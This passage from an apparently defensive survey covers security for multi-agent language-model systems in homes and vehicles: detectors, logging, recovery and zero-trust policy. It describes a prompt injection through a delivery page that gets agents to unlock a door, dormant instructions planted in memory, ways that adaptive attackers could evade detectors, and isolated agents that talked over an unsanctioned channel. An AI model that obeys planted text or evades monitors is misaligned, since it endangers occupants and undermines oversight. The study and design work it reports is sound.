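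Classical consensus protocols can tolerate one Byzantine member in groups of these sizes, but that guarantee doesn't apply here because the models read arguments and decide what to say next instead of following a fixed protocol. An attacker can therefore change how the honest members behave. The tested models are small enough for some edge devices, but larger models might do better.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports the opposite. In most network arrangements, language-model agents solving school mathematics problems from GSM8K withstood up to six malicious nodes, or 85.7% of the group, which implies a group of seven with one honest member. This doesn't disprove the classical limit, which concerns whether honest agents can always agree with each other, because a lone honest agent has no honest peer to disagree with. The experiment measured whether agents finished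 with the right answer. An agent can check a mathematics answer for itself, but it has no comparable way to tell whether a visitor is honest.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) compares agents' accuracy before discussion with their accuracy after six rounds. A designer can make the same comparison to see whether discussion improves or reduces accuracy. However, some of the agents the study counted as faulty were honest but weak, and such agents are easier to resist than an attacker that adapts its arguments.

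In many protocols, a leader proposes an answer for the other agents to accept. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that several malicious leaders in a row can cause long delays, and that a majority may approve a leader's poor answer when a better one was available. The paper proposes a leaderless method, but agents that read each other's answers can still influence one another.

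For the apartment building, collecting signed votes before any discussion would be safer. Later arguments could change "admit" to "refuse", but changing "refuse" to "admit" would need the owner's approval. A persuasive attacker could then delay a visitor but couldn't talk the group into opening the door. These experiments didn't test this arrangement.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is a ledger copied across several machines, which follow a protocol to agree on new blocks of entries. Each block contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. Liu and colleagues include blockchain-based management among their zero-trust mechanisms. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier system that combined a blockchain with voting among several models to set the power of wireless base stations, as a defence against fake ones.

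Proponents have good reasons for wanting such a ledger. In the house, whoever controls the Mac mini could rewrite a log stored there. If the apartment building's agents each kept a copy, no single owner could quietly delete the record of a vote. However, these two surveys share several authors, so their support isn't independent.

The ledger protects an entry after someone has written it. It can't verify that an entry such as "the owner approved this courier" was true when written, so it preserves poisoned entries as well as correct ones. If models supply the entries and all make the same mistake, every copy will contain it. A permanent record on several machines also conflicts with a guest's request to delete personal information. The ledger could store only hashes and leave the information itself in a store that allows deletion.

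Zhan and colleagues call blockchain poorly suited to small edge machines and point to their gateway, where sending messages had 2.7 times the delay. But they measured ordinary MQTT messages and didn't run a blockchain, so they didn't test this claim directly. Their figures do allow a rough estimate of the delay. A common Byzantine protocol for private ledgers needs three rounds of messages. At 35 to 64 milliseconds per round, it would add about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, which is tolerable for operating a front door. This estimate leaves out computation, storage and lost connections. A public blockchain whose members compete to solve puzzles would need far more computing power.

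Availability may be a bigger problem than delay. A private ledger needs four machines to tolerate one Byzantine machine, and three of them must respond before it can add an entry. If the phone is offline and another machine crashes, the ledger can't add entries, so the door must not depend on it.

For a house with one owner, a signed Git history with a copy kept outside the house provides most of the benefit of a blockchain. Anyone with the copy can detect changes to past entries, and adding an entry doesn't require a vote. A blockchain makes more sense for the apartment building or for vehicles from competing companies.

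### Reputation

Reputation schemes adjust an agent's influence according to its past behaviour. They need little computation, and they can reduce the influence of a faulty agent before anyone has worked out what is wrong with it. A simple Bayesian score is

(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2),

where *g* and *b* are the numbers of good and bad entries. After 98 good entries and no bad ones, an agent scores 0.99. If its next entry lets a burglar in, its score falls to 0.98. This is why the patient attacker described in *SuperLocalMemory* is hard to stop. Giving recent or serious errors more weight helps, but it also makes it easier to ruin an honest agent's reputation by feeding it false information.

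The scheme also needs someone to find out which entries were wrong, which isn't always possible. For example, the owner may never learn that the visitor her agents turned away was a friend. An agent with a bad score can also return under a new name unless its identity is tied to a device, so new agents should start with little influence. Even a perfect score shouldn't give an agent permission to open the door.

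## Detecting, containing and undoing a compromise

If the owner comes home to an unlocked front door, the gateway's records may show only that the orchestrating agent requested the unlock. She has to trace that request back through the other agents to find the cause, and then forward to everything else it changed so she can repair the damage. Both steps depend on what the system recorded before anyone knew there was a problem.

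### What to log

Messages in the example house carry an identifier that groups related ones, but it doesn't show which event led to which. Yang and colleagues recommend recording the agents' work as a graph. Its nodes are agents and events, such as untrusted inputs, messages, changes to memory, tool results, delegations and sensitive actions, and its links show where each event got its data, instructions or authority. Of the 20 evaluations in their review that examined full execution traces, only one produced such a graph.

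A simple version gives each event a number and lists the earlier events it drew on. This invented log shows the delivery-page attack in a house without the defences described so far:

| Event | Agent | What happened | Drew on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phone agent | Received the owner's question about a parcel | – |
| 2 | Phone agent | Read the delivery page | 1 |
| 3 | Phone agent | Sent a summary to the orchestrating agent | 1, 2 |
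| 4 | Orchestrating agent | Asked the gateway agent to unlock the door | 3 |
| 5 | Gateway agent | Unlocked the door | 4 |
| 6 | Orchestrating agent | Added "let the courier in" to Friday's calendar | 3 |
| 7 | Orchestrating agent | Started a helper agent to watch for the courier | 3 |
| 8 | Gateway agent | Recorded the hall temperature | – |

The links lead back from event 5 to the delivery page. Following them forward from event 2 shows that the calendar entry and the helper agent are also suspect, but the temperature reading is not. The links also show the order of events when the machines' clocks disagree.

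A link shows only that the page could have influenced the unlock command. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend replaying the events without the suspected cause. Because a language model may respond differently on each run, an investigator should do this several times, with the lock disconnected.

Each record should also include the agent's software and model version, the credential it used, the policy engine's decision and the state of the device before and after. The agents shouldn't be able to edit the log, and another machine should hold a copy. Since the log contains private conversations, the owner needs to limit who can read it and how long the system keeps it.

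The log should record model calls and outside connections as well as messages. When Zhan and colleagues sent the phone agent 109 KB of sensor data, more than its local model could process, the agent framework silently sent the data to a cloud model instead. The MQTT traffic looked normal, and the agent reported only a "brief glitch". The researchers discovered the transfer from the phone's DNS requests, which included a lookup of the cloud provider's address.

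### How a compromise spreads

A compromise spreads most directly from one agent to another through messages. Hostile text can cause an agent to repeat it to other agents, and Yang and colleagues cite an attack called CORBA in which agents that stop working cause others to stop too. A compromise spreads more slowly through memory but lasts longer. For example, Friday's calendar entry will still be there after the phone agent has closed the delivery page.

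New agents are a third route, because a helper may inherit its creator's notes and permissions, including any planted instructions. Helpers can also distort a vote. If two Byzantine agents in a group of seven each create a helper that counts as a voter, four of the nine voters are Byzantine, which is more than the group can tolerate.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread of false answers through messages. Some agents in each group had instructions to spread misinformation about multiple-choice commonsense questions. All the agents answered, then exchanged messages for three rounds. The table gives the percentage of agents with wrong or malicious answers.

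| Network shape | GPT-4o-mini, before discussion | GPT-4o-mini, after three rounds | DeepSeek-V3, before discussion | DeepSeek-V3, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 29.06 | 45.93 | 23.75 | 55.21 |
| Tree | 29.06 | 45.31 | 24.68 | 63.43 |
| Star | 29.06 | 48.75 | 24.68 | 74.37 |
| Random | 28.75 | 54.23 | 23.75 | 76.25 |

The starting figures include honest mistakes, so the rise matters more than the final number. False answers spread furthest in the star and random networks, where agents were better connected, but network shape had a much larger effect for DeepSeek-V3. The example house has too few agents to show this effect, because its network, with the orchestrating agent in the middle, is both a chain and a star.

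The type of question also mattered. On school mathematics problems, which agents can check for themselves, DeepSeek-V3's error rate rose only from 8.33% to 10.00% in a chain and fell slightly in a random network.

### How a graph-based detector works

G-Safeguard is also the name of the detector that Wang and colleagues built to stop this spread. It works in four steps:

1. After each round of messages, it builds a graph with one node for each agent and a link for each connection. A small language model turns each agent's messages, and the messages on each link, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
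2. A graph neural network updates each agent's numbers using those of the agents that send it messages. The result reflects both what the agent wrote and what its neighbours told it.
3. A classifier converts the result into a probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The system cuts the outgoing links of agents with a high probability before the next round.

With G-Safeguard, between 28.75% and 32.18% of DeepSeek-V3 agents' answers were wrong after three rounds, depending on the network. The detector also worked in groups larger than the eight-agent ones used to train it. In a group of 65 agents, attackers misled 50.77% of the agents without G-Safeguard and 11.54% with it.

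G-Safeguard was less effective against attacks through tools. It reduced their success rate by an average of 12.67 percentage points, but with Claude 3.5 Haiku the rate rose in all four network shapes. In the star network, for example, it rose from 16.67% to 25.00%. Designers should therefore test the detector with the models their agents use.

### Attacks the detector hasn't seen

G-Safeguard learns from examples with the compromised agents labelled. A household has no such examples, and a new attack may not resemble the old ones. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on normal conversations only.

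BlindGuard represents agent *i*'s answer as a list of numbers *x*ᵢ. It combines *x*ᵢ with a weighted average for the agent's neighbours and an average for the whole group, and a small neural network turns these into a summary *z*ᵢ. To create artificial attackers for training, it adds random noise to some of the normal answers:

*x̃*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *α*‖*x*ᵢ‖ · *ε*/‖*ε*‖,

where *ε* is a random direction and *α* sets the amount of noise. Training moves the summaries of normal agents closer together and those of the noisy ones further away. In use, agent *i* in a group of *N* gets the score

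*s*ᵢ = −(1/*N*) Σⱼ sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ),

where sim measures how similar two summaries are. The agents least like the rest get the highest scores, and the system cuts their links.

Miao and colleagues measured both detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen compromised agent scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 50%. G-Safeguard scored between 93.78% and 100% on the attack types it was trained on. BlindGuard scored between 59.55% and 93.78%. It passed 80% in only 11 of the 24 main tests, although Miao and colleagues describe it as comparable in most cases, with an AUC above 80%.

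The order reversed when they trained G-Safeguard on prompt injections and tested both detectors on poisoned memories:

| Network shape | Attack success, no defence | G-Safeguard: AUC | G-Safeguard: attack success | BlindGuard: AUC | BlindGuard: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 26.67 | 59.56 | 19.00 | 73.33 | 9.00 |
| Tree | 21.33 | 60.44 | 16.70 | 78.67 | 8.00 |
| Star | 27.00 | 64.00 | 10.67 | 75.56 | 7.33 |
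| Random | 24.00 | 60.44 | 13.33 | 78.22 | 13.33 |

(All figures are percentages.)

G-Safeguard identified attackers only slightly better than guessing here, but attack success still fell. In the random network, attack success ended up the same with both detectors, even though BlindGuard was much better at finding the attackers. Cutting links may slow the spread even when some honest agents are cut off. Testers could check this by comparing these results with those from cutting off three agents at random.

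The attacks in both papers came from fixed datasets. An attacker who knows how BlindGuard works could write messages that resemble those of other agents, or compromise enough agents that the honest ones look unusual. Adaptive attacks defeated most of the input filters tested against them, and there is no obvious reason to expect these detectors to do better.

### False alarms

Every BlindGuard test had exactly three compromised agents, and the detector always flagged the three agents with the highest scores. If no agents were compromised, this rule would still cut off three honest ones, and in the example house it would cut off every agent.

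A detector for everyday use must rarely raise false alarms. *Skynet* (2026), which looks for unusual workflows, uses normal runs to set a threshold intended to keep false alarms below 1% of those runs. On previously unseen normal runs, the rate was about 0.89%.

That is still a lot of alarms for a household. If the agents carry out 200 tasks a day, the owner would get nearly two false alarms a day. If one task in 10,000 is compromised, she would get about 89 false alarms for each real one, even if the detector never missed an attack. The normal runs came from simulated household, science and shopping tasks, so the rate in a real house could differ.

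*LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for groups of agents, lets the user choose the threshold, because catching more problems also means more false alarms. A designer can use two thresholds. A message that scores above the lower one could make the enforcement point hold any unlock command until the owner approves it, while only a score above the second, much higher one would isolate an agent.

An independent test suggests that detection without labelled examples is harder than the BlindGuard results imply. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 methods, including G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, on ordinary errors that agents made while solving escape-room puzzles. G-Safeguard had an AUC of 83% when trained on fully labelled data, but XGBoost, a general-purpose classifier, reached 88%. The best method trained only on normal behaviour reached 70%, and those with no training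 on the task reached at most about 60%. The errors were unintentional, so these figures don't show how well the methods detect attacks.

Ma and colleagues also found that the first error in a chain was harder to detect than similar errors that occurred alone, while errors in the middle were easier to detect. An alarm may therefore point to the gateway even though the problem began with the phone agent. The investigator should follow the log back from the alarm before deciding which agent to isolate.

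### Monitoring one neighbourhood or the whole system

A monitor on the gateway can closely examine every command the gateway agent receives. In the delivery-page attack, it would find a properly signed request to let in a courier. A monitor that covers the whole system could also find that the owner had asked only for a delivery time.

Miao and colleagues removed data about an agent's neighbours and the group from BlindGuard's input to test whether it helps detection. Detection became worse when they removed either kind of data, and much worse when they removed both. They explain that colluding agents can look normal to their neighbours but still differ from the rest of the group. This evidence is limited because it comes from one type of attack.

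A global monitor covers more, but Yang and colleagues point out that it may have to rely on less detailed records and that it gathers sensitive information in one place. If it can also isolate agents, an attacker who takes it over can disable every agent in the house.

*SentinelAgent*, a 2025 monitoring design unrelated to the delegation scheme of the same name, checks individual agents, the links between them and complete paths. It uses a language model to interpret what it finds and intervene. The model can detect that a request doesn't fit the owner's question, which a fixed rule might miss, but it is open to prompt injection. In Ma and colleagues' tests, detectors based on language models also cost about a hundred times as much to run as conventional ones.

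A sensible arrangement for the house is to have fixed rules at the lock and a slower monitor, on a separate machine, that reads every agent's logs. The monitor should have no device credentials. It could send the enforcement point requests to hold commands, but not to open anything.

### Can a monitor stop a lock in time?

The 150 commands that Zhan and colleagues timed break down into these stages:

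| Stage | Mean (ms) | 95th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| The command reaches the broker | 36.4 | 38 |
| The gateway checks the light's state | 28.6 | 31 |
| Home Assistant switches the light | 27.6 | 64 |
| Home Assistant confirms the change | 24.1 | 31 |
| Whole sequence | 116.7 | 152 |

The whole sequence took no more than 152 ms for 95% of commands. If a lock's bolt finishes moving 500 ms after publication, a monitor that receives the record at 152 ms has 348 ms left to decide whether to stop the bolt and to have the stop command carried out. At the average times in the table, that command takes about 36 ms to reach the broker and Home Assistant takes about 28 ms to carry it out, which leaves roughly 284 ms for the decision.

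The trials used lights, though, and the 500 ms for a lock is only Zhan and colleagues' estimate. A light can confirm its new state almost immediately, but a lock has to wait until its bolt has finished moving. A monitor for a lock would therefore have to read the command when it reaches the broker instead of waiting for confirmation. That would give it more time to decide, about 400 ms by the same calculation. But it could stop the door from opening only if the lock accepts a new command while its bolt is moving.

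A fixed rule could run within 284 ms, but a local language model probably couldn't, since even a short prompt took almost two seconds to process on one of the development boards described earlier. G-Safeguard would also be too late, because it analyses messages only at the end of a round. For a lock, holding the command until the checks finish is safer than trying to stop the bolt afterwards. Fast monitoring is more useful for actions that take longer, such as closing a motorised valve, which Zhan and colleagues estimate takes one to two seconds.

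### Why containment isn't recovery

Containment stops a compromise from spreading but doesn't undo what has already happened. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some agents are already compromised by the time G-Safeguard identifies an attacker. Cutting off the phone agent after event 3 in the log wouldn't remove the calendar entry or stop the helper agent.

Cutting links between agents also works only if the system controls all of them. Agents can still influence each other through a shared calendar, file or messaging app after the broker blocks their messages. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated communicated through an unsanctioned channel, though in a data-centre evaluation rather than an edge deployment.

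### A recovery procedure

According to Yang and colleagues, recovery means finding everything that descends from the compromise, revoking the authority it passed on, repairing stored information and checking that the system is secure again. In the house, this could work as follows:

1. Isolate the agent. The enforcement point rejects the phone agent's commands, and the broker blocks its messages in both directions, so that it can't send instructions or receive private information. The owner also blocks its access to the calendar, shared files and Home Assistant. She leaves the phone switched on, because a restart could erase evidence from its memory. If the suspect is the orchestrating agent, most automation stops, so she needs manual controls.
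2. Revoke its authority. The verifier stops renewing the agent's certificate, and the policy engine cancels its tokens and all tokens derived from them. The owner replaces any passwords or access tokens the agent could read. An enforcement point that is offline may not learn about the cancellation, so tokens need short expiry times as well.
3. Trace copied data and delegated authority. Starting from event 2, the investigator follows the log to the summary, the unlock command, the calendar entry and the helper agent. If nobody knows when the compromise began, everything the agent wrote since the last time it was known to be sound is suspect.
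4. Restore the system. The owner ends the helper agent, reinstalls signed software where necessary and starts each affected agent with a clean conversation. She returns the calendar to a version from before event 2, then adds back later entries that don't depend on it.
5. Verify the result. With the lock disconnected, a tester replays the attack. The tester also checks that the enforcement point refuses the old tokens, that a search of the calendar no longer finds the planted request and that the recorded state of each device matches its real state.
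6. Readmit the agent. It gets new keys and only a few permissions, such as reading the weather but not requesting access to the door. The owner can add more after a period without problems.

The order of the recovery steps matters. If the owner restores the calendar before revoking the old credentials, the attacker can use them to change the calendar again. If she wipes the phone before tracing the copies, she may lose the only record of what the agent sent. Verification also has to confirm that the original weakness is fixed, because an agent restored to its earlier state would follow the same planted text the next time it visited the delivery page.

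Tracing is probably the hardest step. One agent can summarize the planted sentence, and another can turn that summary into a plan, so a search for the original words will miss later versions. If the log doesn't link those versions to the original, the owner may have to discard every note written since the compromise, including useful ones.

### What rollback can and can't undo

A task that involves several agents and devices is harder to undo than a change to a file, because it has no single earlier version to restore. Database designers handle a similar problem with sagas, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga divides a long task into steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ and gives each step a compensating action *C*ᵢ. If step *T*ₖ₊₁ fails, the system runs *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁, which reverses the completed steps from last to first.

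SagaLLM, a 2025 design by Edward Chang and Longling Geng, applies this idea to groups of language-model agents. It records each step outside the models' context, checks the agents' outputs and runs compensating actions when a plan fails. Chang and Geng tested it on planning problems, including plans that had to change after a disruption. The tests support using sagas when an agent makes a mistake or circumstances change, but they don't show that a system can recover from an attack. A compromised agent could report that a harmful step had succeeded, and then nothing would trigger the compensating action. It could also supply a harmful compensating action, so the developer should write these actions in advance.

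The shared Git record in Zhan and colleagues' house also lets agents recover a task's state after a restart, though the team didn't measure this. Yang and colleagues found that researchers have evaluated recovery less directly than prevention and containment, so there is little basis for estimating how long a household would need to recover from a compromise.

Compensation is also weaker than reversal when an action affects the physical world:

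| Action | Compensating action | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a light | Switch it on | Usually nothing important |
| Turn up the heating | Turn it down | The energy already used |
| Unlock the front door | Lock it | Someone may have entered |
| Show the camera feed to a stranger | End the connection | The stranger has seen the room and may have a recording |
| Switch off a freezer | Switch it on | The food may have thawed |
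| Open a water valve | Close it | Water may have damaged the floor |
| Cut or heat a part in a factory | Stop the machine | The material has changed |

If an action can't be fully undone, the designer should put it at the end of the task, after every step that might fail. For example, agents that need to confirm a booking, check the courier's identity and open the door should open the door last. Then, if either of the first two steps fails, the system can cancel the booking without having let anyone in.

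## Combining the controls and keeping them working offline

Leaving the unlock until last protects the house only if the checks before it can still run. Many of those checks depend on a component on another machine, which can become unreachable if the connection breaks. Researchers have proposed several designs that combine the controls, but have paid little attention to lost connections.

### A zero-trust design for a vehicle

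Liu and colleagues illustrate their design with a self-driving car whose passenger asks for a destination in ordinary language. They name four principles for the whole design, and the table matches these principles to the design's parts.

| Part | What it does | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the car and in roadside units | Describe the scene and plan the route. The perception model can read the cameras but can't reach the steering. | Least privilege |
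| Cloud models | Help with difficult planning, and act as the policy engine | Explicit verification |
| Identity module | Gives every model a key pair, a certificate and short-lived session credentials | Explicit verification |
| Communication gateway, in the cloud | Carries every message between models and blocks those that the policy doesn't allow | Segmentation |
| Input check | Looks for suspicious instructions in the passenger's request | Explicit verification |
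| Output check | Compares each proposed action with rules and the current situation | Explicit verification |
| Audit and anomaly detection | Records messages and decisions, and flags behaviour such as a planning model trying to steer | Continuous monitoring |

A journey goes through these steps:

1. Registration. Each model in the car generates a key pair and registers with a cloud model. The policy engine sets up the access rules, and logging begins.
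2. Request. The passenger's request goes through the input check. If it looks abnormal, the system quarantines it for further checks.
3. Planning. The planning models propose a decision, a cloud model reviews complex cases, and separate safety models assess the result.
4. Execution. The output check tests each command against safety limits, traffic law and what the car can physically do. Only models with explicit permission can start a lane change or apply the brakes.
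5. Isolation. If a model behaves suspiciously, a cloud model cuts it off and the others carry on.

Liu and colleagues call the design a vision and report no measurements of the assembled system. They rate the overhead of running zero trust as high, because it requires continuous authentication and monitoring, but don't quantify it. They also list perimeter security as suited to settings with few resources and zero trust as suited to the edge, although most edge devices have few resources. More usefully, they warn about partial adoption, because a system that checks identities but doesn't monitor behaviour lets an attacker who gets inside stay there.

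Several steps need more work before anyone could build them. Registration should include attestation, because any program can generate a key pair. The policy engine is a language model, which is a risky choice for commands that move a car. If the cloud gateway carries every message, messages from the perception model to the planning model have to pass through a data centre, which defeats the purpose of running both in the car.

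Isolation has a similar gap. If the car has only one perception model, cutting it off leaves the car unable to detect its surroundings, so the other agents can't carry on as before. There is little evidence about how well teams of agents work after losing a member. None of the 45 studies that Moghaddam and colleagues surveyed reorganised its team of agents while the system was running.

### Designs for connected devices and the open web

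Li and colleagues cover large general-purpose models across the Internet of Things, including models that many devices train together. Their four principles are least privilege, continuous verification, data protection, and behavioural analytics. They differ from Liu and colleagues mainly in making data protection a separate principle, which makes sense when devices exchange training updates.

The principles work as a loop. For example, if a thermostat starts sending large amounts of encrypted data at odd hours, behavioural analytics would detect the change, and the system would isolate the thermostat and alert an administrator. Li and colleagues also propose putting lightweight models on gateways, so authentication and other checks continue when the cloud link is unreliable. This suits a house or factory better than a design that makes all its decisions in the cloud.

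The supporting measurements come from separate systems, so they don't show how the whole design would perform. Li and colleagues cite a smart-home prototype that re-evaluated permissions in under 10 milliseconds using locally stored information, and an industrial test in which devices were cut off within 1.5 seconds of abnormal behaviour.

*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) addresses agents from different organisations that find and use one another online. It focuses mainly on planted instructions that lie dormant in an agent's memory. In its example, a comment in an uploaded file tells a scheduling agent to approve one man's meetings without confirmation. The agent stores the comment, and days later a request that mentions him triggers the instruction.

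The design has five layers: identity and discovery, access control, enforcement while the agent runs, a "trust engine" that scores behaviour, and economic incentives such as deposits that a misbehaving agent forfeits. Policy management is central, but the enforcement points are spread through the system. An agent's trust score *T* falls over time unless new evidence of good behaviour arrives:

*T*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *T*(*t*) × e^(−λΔ*t*),

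where λ sets the speed of the decline. One of their example policies requires a score above 0.8. Suppose the gateway agent in the house starts at 0.95 and its score halves every 24 hours. If it loses contact with the trust engine, it reaches 0.8 after about six hours and loses access. This happens whether the agent is honest or compromised, so offline the score works as an expiry time that is hard to predict. Huang and colleagues don't discuss lost connections.

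They do claim a mathematical limit on successful attacks. If layer *i* detects an attack with probability *P*ᵢ, and an attack would succeed with probability ε without any defence, then the chance of success is at most

ε × (1 − *P*₁) × (1 − *P*₂) × … × (1 − *P*ₖ).

If three layers each detect 80% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.8% of otherwise successful attacks would get through. But in this design all three layers use the same trust score, so an agent that has behaved well for months could get past several of them at once. If all three missed the same attacks, 20% would get through.

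Huang and colleagues report times of 5 to 20 milliseconds for an access decision and 100 to 500 milliseconds for a behavioural assessment, but they don't describe the hardware or the test. Their prototype covers attack detection, trust scoring and basic identity management, so it doesn't test all five layers. The trust scoring uses a Gemini model, which would also be lost in an outage if it ran in the cloud.

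### One unlock request from start to finish

The combined controls would handle a request in the house as follows. The policy engine runs on the Mac mini, and the enforcement point is a separate program on the gateway, directly in front of the lock. The owner arrives home and tells her phone to unlock the front door.

| Step | Where | What it checks | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner confirms the request | An app on the phone that the agents can't operate | Her fingerprint and the choice of door | The app signs nothing, so the later steps have no proof that she asked |
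| The phone agent reads the request | Phone | Whether the text came from the owner or another source | The agent may use the text as information but not as an instruction |
| The phone agent messages the orchestrating agent | Broker, then the Mac mini's runtime | Topic permission, certificate, signature, recipient, counter and expiry | The message is discarded before the model sees it |
| The orchestrating agent asks for permission | Policy engine | The phone's software and distance, any theft report, and the owner's signed request | No token, and the owner sees the reason |
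| The orchestrating agent sends the command | Broker, then the gateway's runtime | The same message checks | The command is discarded and logged |
| The gateway agent operates the lock | Enforcement point | The token chain, the exact command, remaining uses and known revocations | The door stays locked |
| The bolt moves | Enforcement point | Whether the lock's reported state matches the command | The owner gets an alert |

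The attack through the delivery page could get past the input filter and the message checks, but the policy engine would block it because the owner had signed only a question about her parcel. A thief with the phone would need her fingerprint, and could no longer use the phone's certificate once she reported the theft.

The Mac mini is still a weak point, because an attacker who controlled it could approve anything. The enforcement point should check the owner's signature itself, using a public key that the Mac mini can't replace. An attacker could then block the owner's requests but not forge them.

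The enforcement point should treat a refusal differently from a missing answer. After a refusal, the agents should stop rather than look for another route, such as Home Assistant's web interface. If no answer comes, the door stays locked and the offline rules apply. The owner should see the full reason for a refusal, but the agent should get only the result, because an attacker who controls the agent could use the details to improve the next attempt.

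Nobody has measured this whole sequence on one system.

### Where the policy engine should run

Liu and colleagues put both the message gateway and the policy engine in the cloud. If the house used their design, an internet outage would stop the phone agent from sending messages to the Mac mini in the next room.

| | In the cloud | On site, on the Mac mini | On the device, in the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
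| Delay | One internet round trip per decision | Roughly 0.1 seconds through the broker | Under 10 milliseconds in the prototype that Li and colleagues cite |
| Exposure | The provider learns who opens which door and when, and one breach could affect many homes | Records stay in the house, but a thief can take the machine | An attacker who takes over the gateway may control both the decision and the lock |
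| Freshness of policy | Changes apply at once | The owner's changes at home apply at once; outside changes need the internet | As old as the last update |
| Internet fails | No new decisions | Decisions continue | Decisions continue |
| Home network fails | No new decisions | No decisions reach the gateway | Decisions continue |

The estimate for the Mac mini uses Zhan and colleagues' message times. Messages took an average of 64 milliseconds to reach the broker from the gateway and 36 from the orchestrating agent. An internet round trip to a nearby data centre can be faster than either, so availability and privacy are better reasons than delay to keep the front door's policy engine at home.

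Delay matters much more in a car. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels almost 3 metres in 0.1 seconds, and nearly a kilometre in the 35.7 seconds that the phone in Zhan and colleagues' house was unreachable. Braking and steering decisions therefore have to be made in the car.

For the house, it makes sense to have the owner edit the policy through a cloud service, the Mac mini make everyday decisions, and the enforcement point keep a small signed copy of the rules for outages. Each copy needs the same protection against rollback as a software update, or an attacker could restore an old copy that still gives a former tenant access.

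### Cached permissions and late revocation

A cached permission is a token that the enforcement point can check without contacting the policy engine. Suppose that at 14:00 a cloud policy engine gives the phone agent a token that lets it open the garage for one hour without a fresh fingerprint, and the internet connection fails at 14:10.

If the connection returns at 14:25, the owner may never notice. If it stays down until 15:30, the token expires at 15:00 and the garage rejects the phone's commands for half an hour.

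Suppose someone steals the phone at 14:12, and the owner reports the theft from a neighbour's phone at 14:15. The policy engine cancels the token immediately but can't send the cancellation to the enforcement point, so the thief can open the garage for another 45 minutes. If the owner had cancelled the token just after it was issued, with the connection already down, the delay would have been almost the full hour.

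If each token lasts for a time *L* and the system renews it every *r*, the newest token has between *L* − *r* and *L* left when the connection fails. The system can therefore always keep working through an outage of up to *L* − *r*, but a revocation may take up to *L* to take effect.

| Lifetime | Renewed every | Outage always covered | Longest revocation delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
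| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 55 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours |

Renewing tokens frequently lets them last through longer outages without increasing the longest revocation delay. But a token that always lasts through a twelve-hour outage can also remain usable for at least twelve hours after it is revoked. A designer can choose a different token lifetime for each action, such as a day for the hall light and ten minutes for the garage.

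Revocation is fast while the network works. Zhan and colleagues found that publishing a message to a shared topic took 35 milliseconds regardless of how many agents subscribed to it, whereas sending it separately to four agents took 55. A thief therefore has a reason to cut the connection first. Cutting it is less useful if the enforcement point requires local approval for the garage after, say, a minute offline, but a household with an unreliable connection would then have to approve many more requests.

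A physical button on the gateway that cancels all cached tokens would also help. It works without a network and can only remove permissions, so a guest who presses it causes some inconvenience but can't open anything.

After a power cut, the enforcement point should reject cached tokens until it has the correct time, since an expired token might otherwise look valid. It should also keep each token's remaining number of uses in permanent storage.

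### What should stop, continue or need approval

Offline rules should be in place before an outage, because an agent that writes its own rules during one could write them to suit an attacker. For each action, the designer can compare the harm from a wrong command with the harm from doing nothing. A possible set of rules for the house is:

| Rule while offline | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Lock a door; operate the lights; keep the heating within a fixed range; sound the smoke alarm; write to the local log | A wrong command does little harm, or stopping would do more |
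| Ask someone on site | Unlock the front door or garage; switch off the burglar alarm; set the heating outside its range | The right answer depends on who is there |
| Stop | Add an agent or key; extend a permission; install software; show the camera feed to a new viewer | The action can wait, and a mistake could outlast the outage |

Approval has to work locally too, for example through a keypad or fingerprint reader wired to the gateway rather than a phone app that sends the owner's answer through a data centre. An ordinary key should always open the front door in case the gateway itself fails.

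In Zhan and colleagues' house, an internet outage would also cut the agents off from their models, since all three are listed with cloud models. The Mac mini could still approve requests, but the agents could not make any. Simple Home Assistant automations and commands from wall switches could keep working. If the gateway falls back to a small local model, that model should have fewer permissions than the cloud model, because it may be easier to fool. The policy engine can do this by giving each model its own set of permissions.

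Zhan and colleagues suggest that agents delay safety-critical actions when the network seems unstable, and say that nobody has explored how to include network health in an agent's planning. Putting this rule in the enforcement point would be safer, because it would then apply regardless of the model's output. The rule should also cover only actions that can wait, as unlocking a garage usually can, and not urgent ones such as shutting off a leaking water pipe.

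When it reconnects, the enforcement point should first receive revocations and policy changes, then send its log, and only then accept new commands. Some brokers store messages for offline machines, so an unlock command sent at 14:20 could arrive at 16:00. The expiry check on messages should reject it.

### Why stopping everything isn't safe

Stopping physical equipment during an outage can cause harm, even though it might seem the policy most consistent with zero trust, which denies any request that can't be verified. If heating switches off in January, pipes can freeze, and a factory may need its cooling or ventilation to keep running. A car that stops in the middle of a motorway because it has lost contact with its policy engine endangers the people behind it.

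It would also let attackers switch off the whole house by jamming the WiFi or cutting the cable, without stealing any credentials.

The 2023 revision of NIST's guide to operational technology, meaning equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, takes a similar view. It notes that some industrial controllers can't support zero-trust components. It advises organisations to consider what would happen if those components added delay or became unavailable, and to provide enough redundancy to protect safety.

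A better approach is to grant no new permissions while letting essential functions continue within fixed limits. A car that loses its connection could keep braking and steering with its onboard models until it reaches a safe place to stop, then refuse to start another journey. In Liu and colleagues' design, this would require moving both the permission to brake and the output check for braking into the car.

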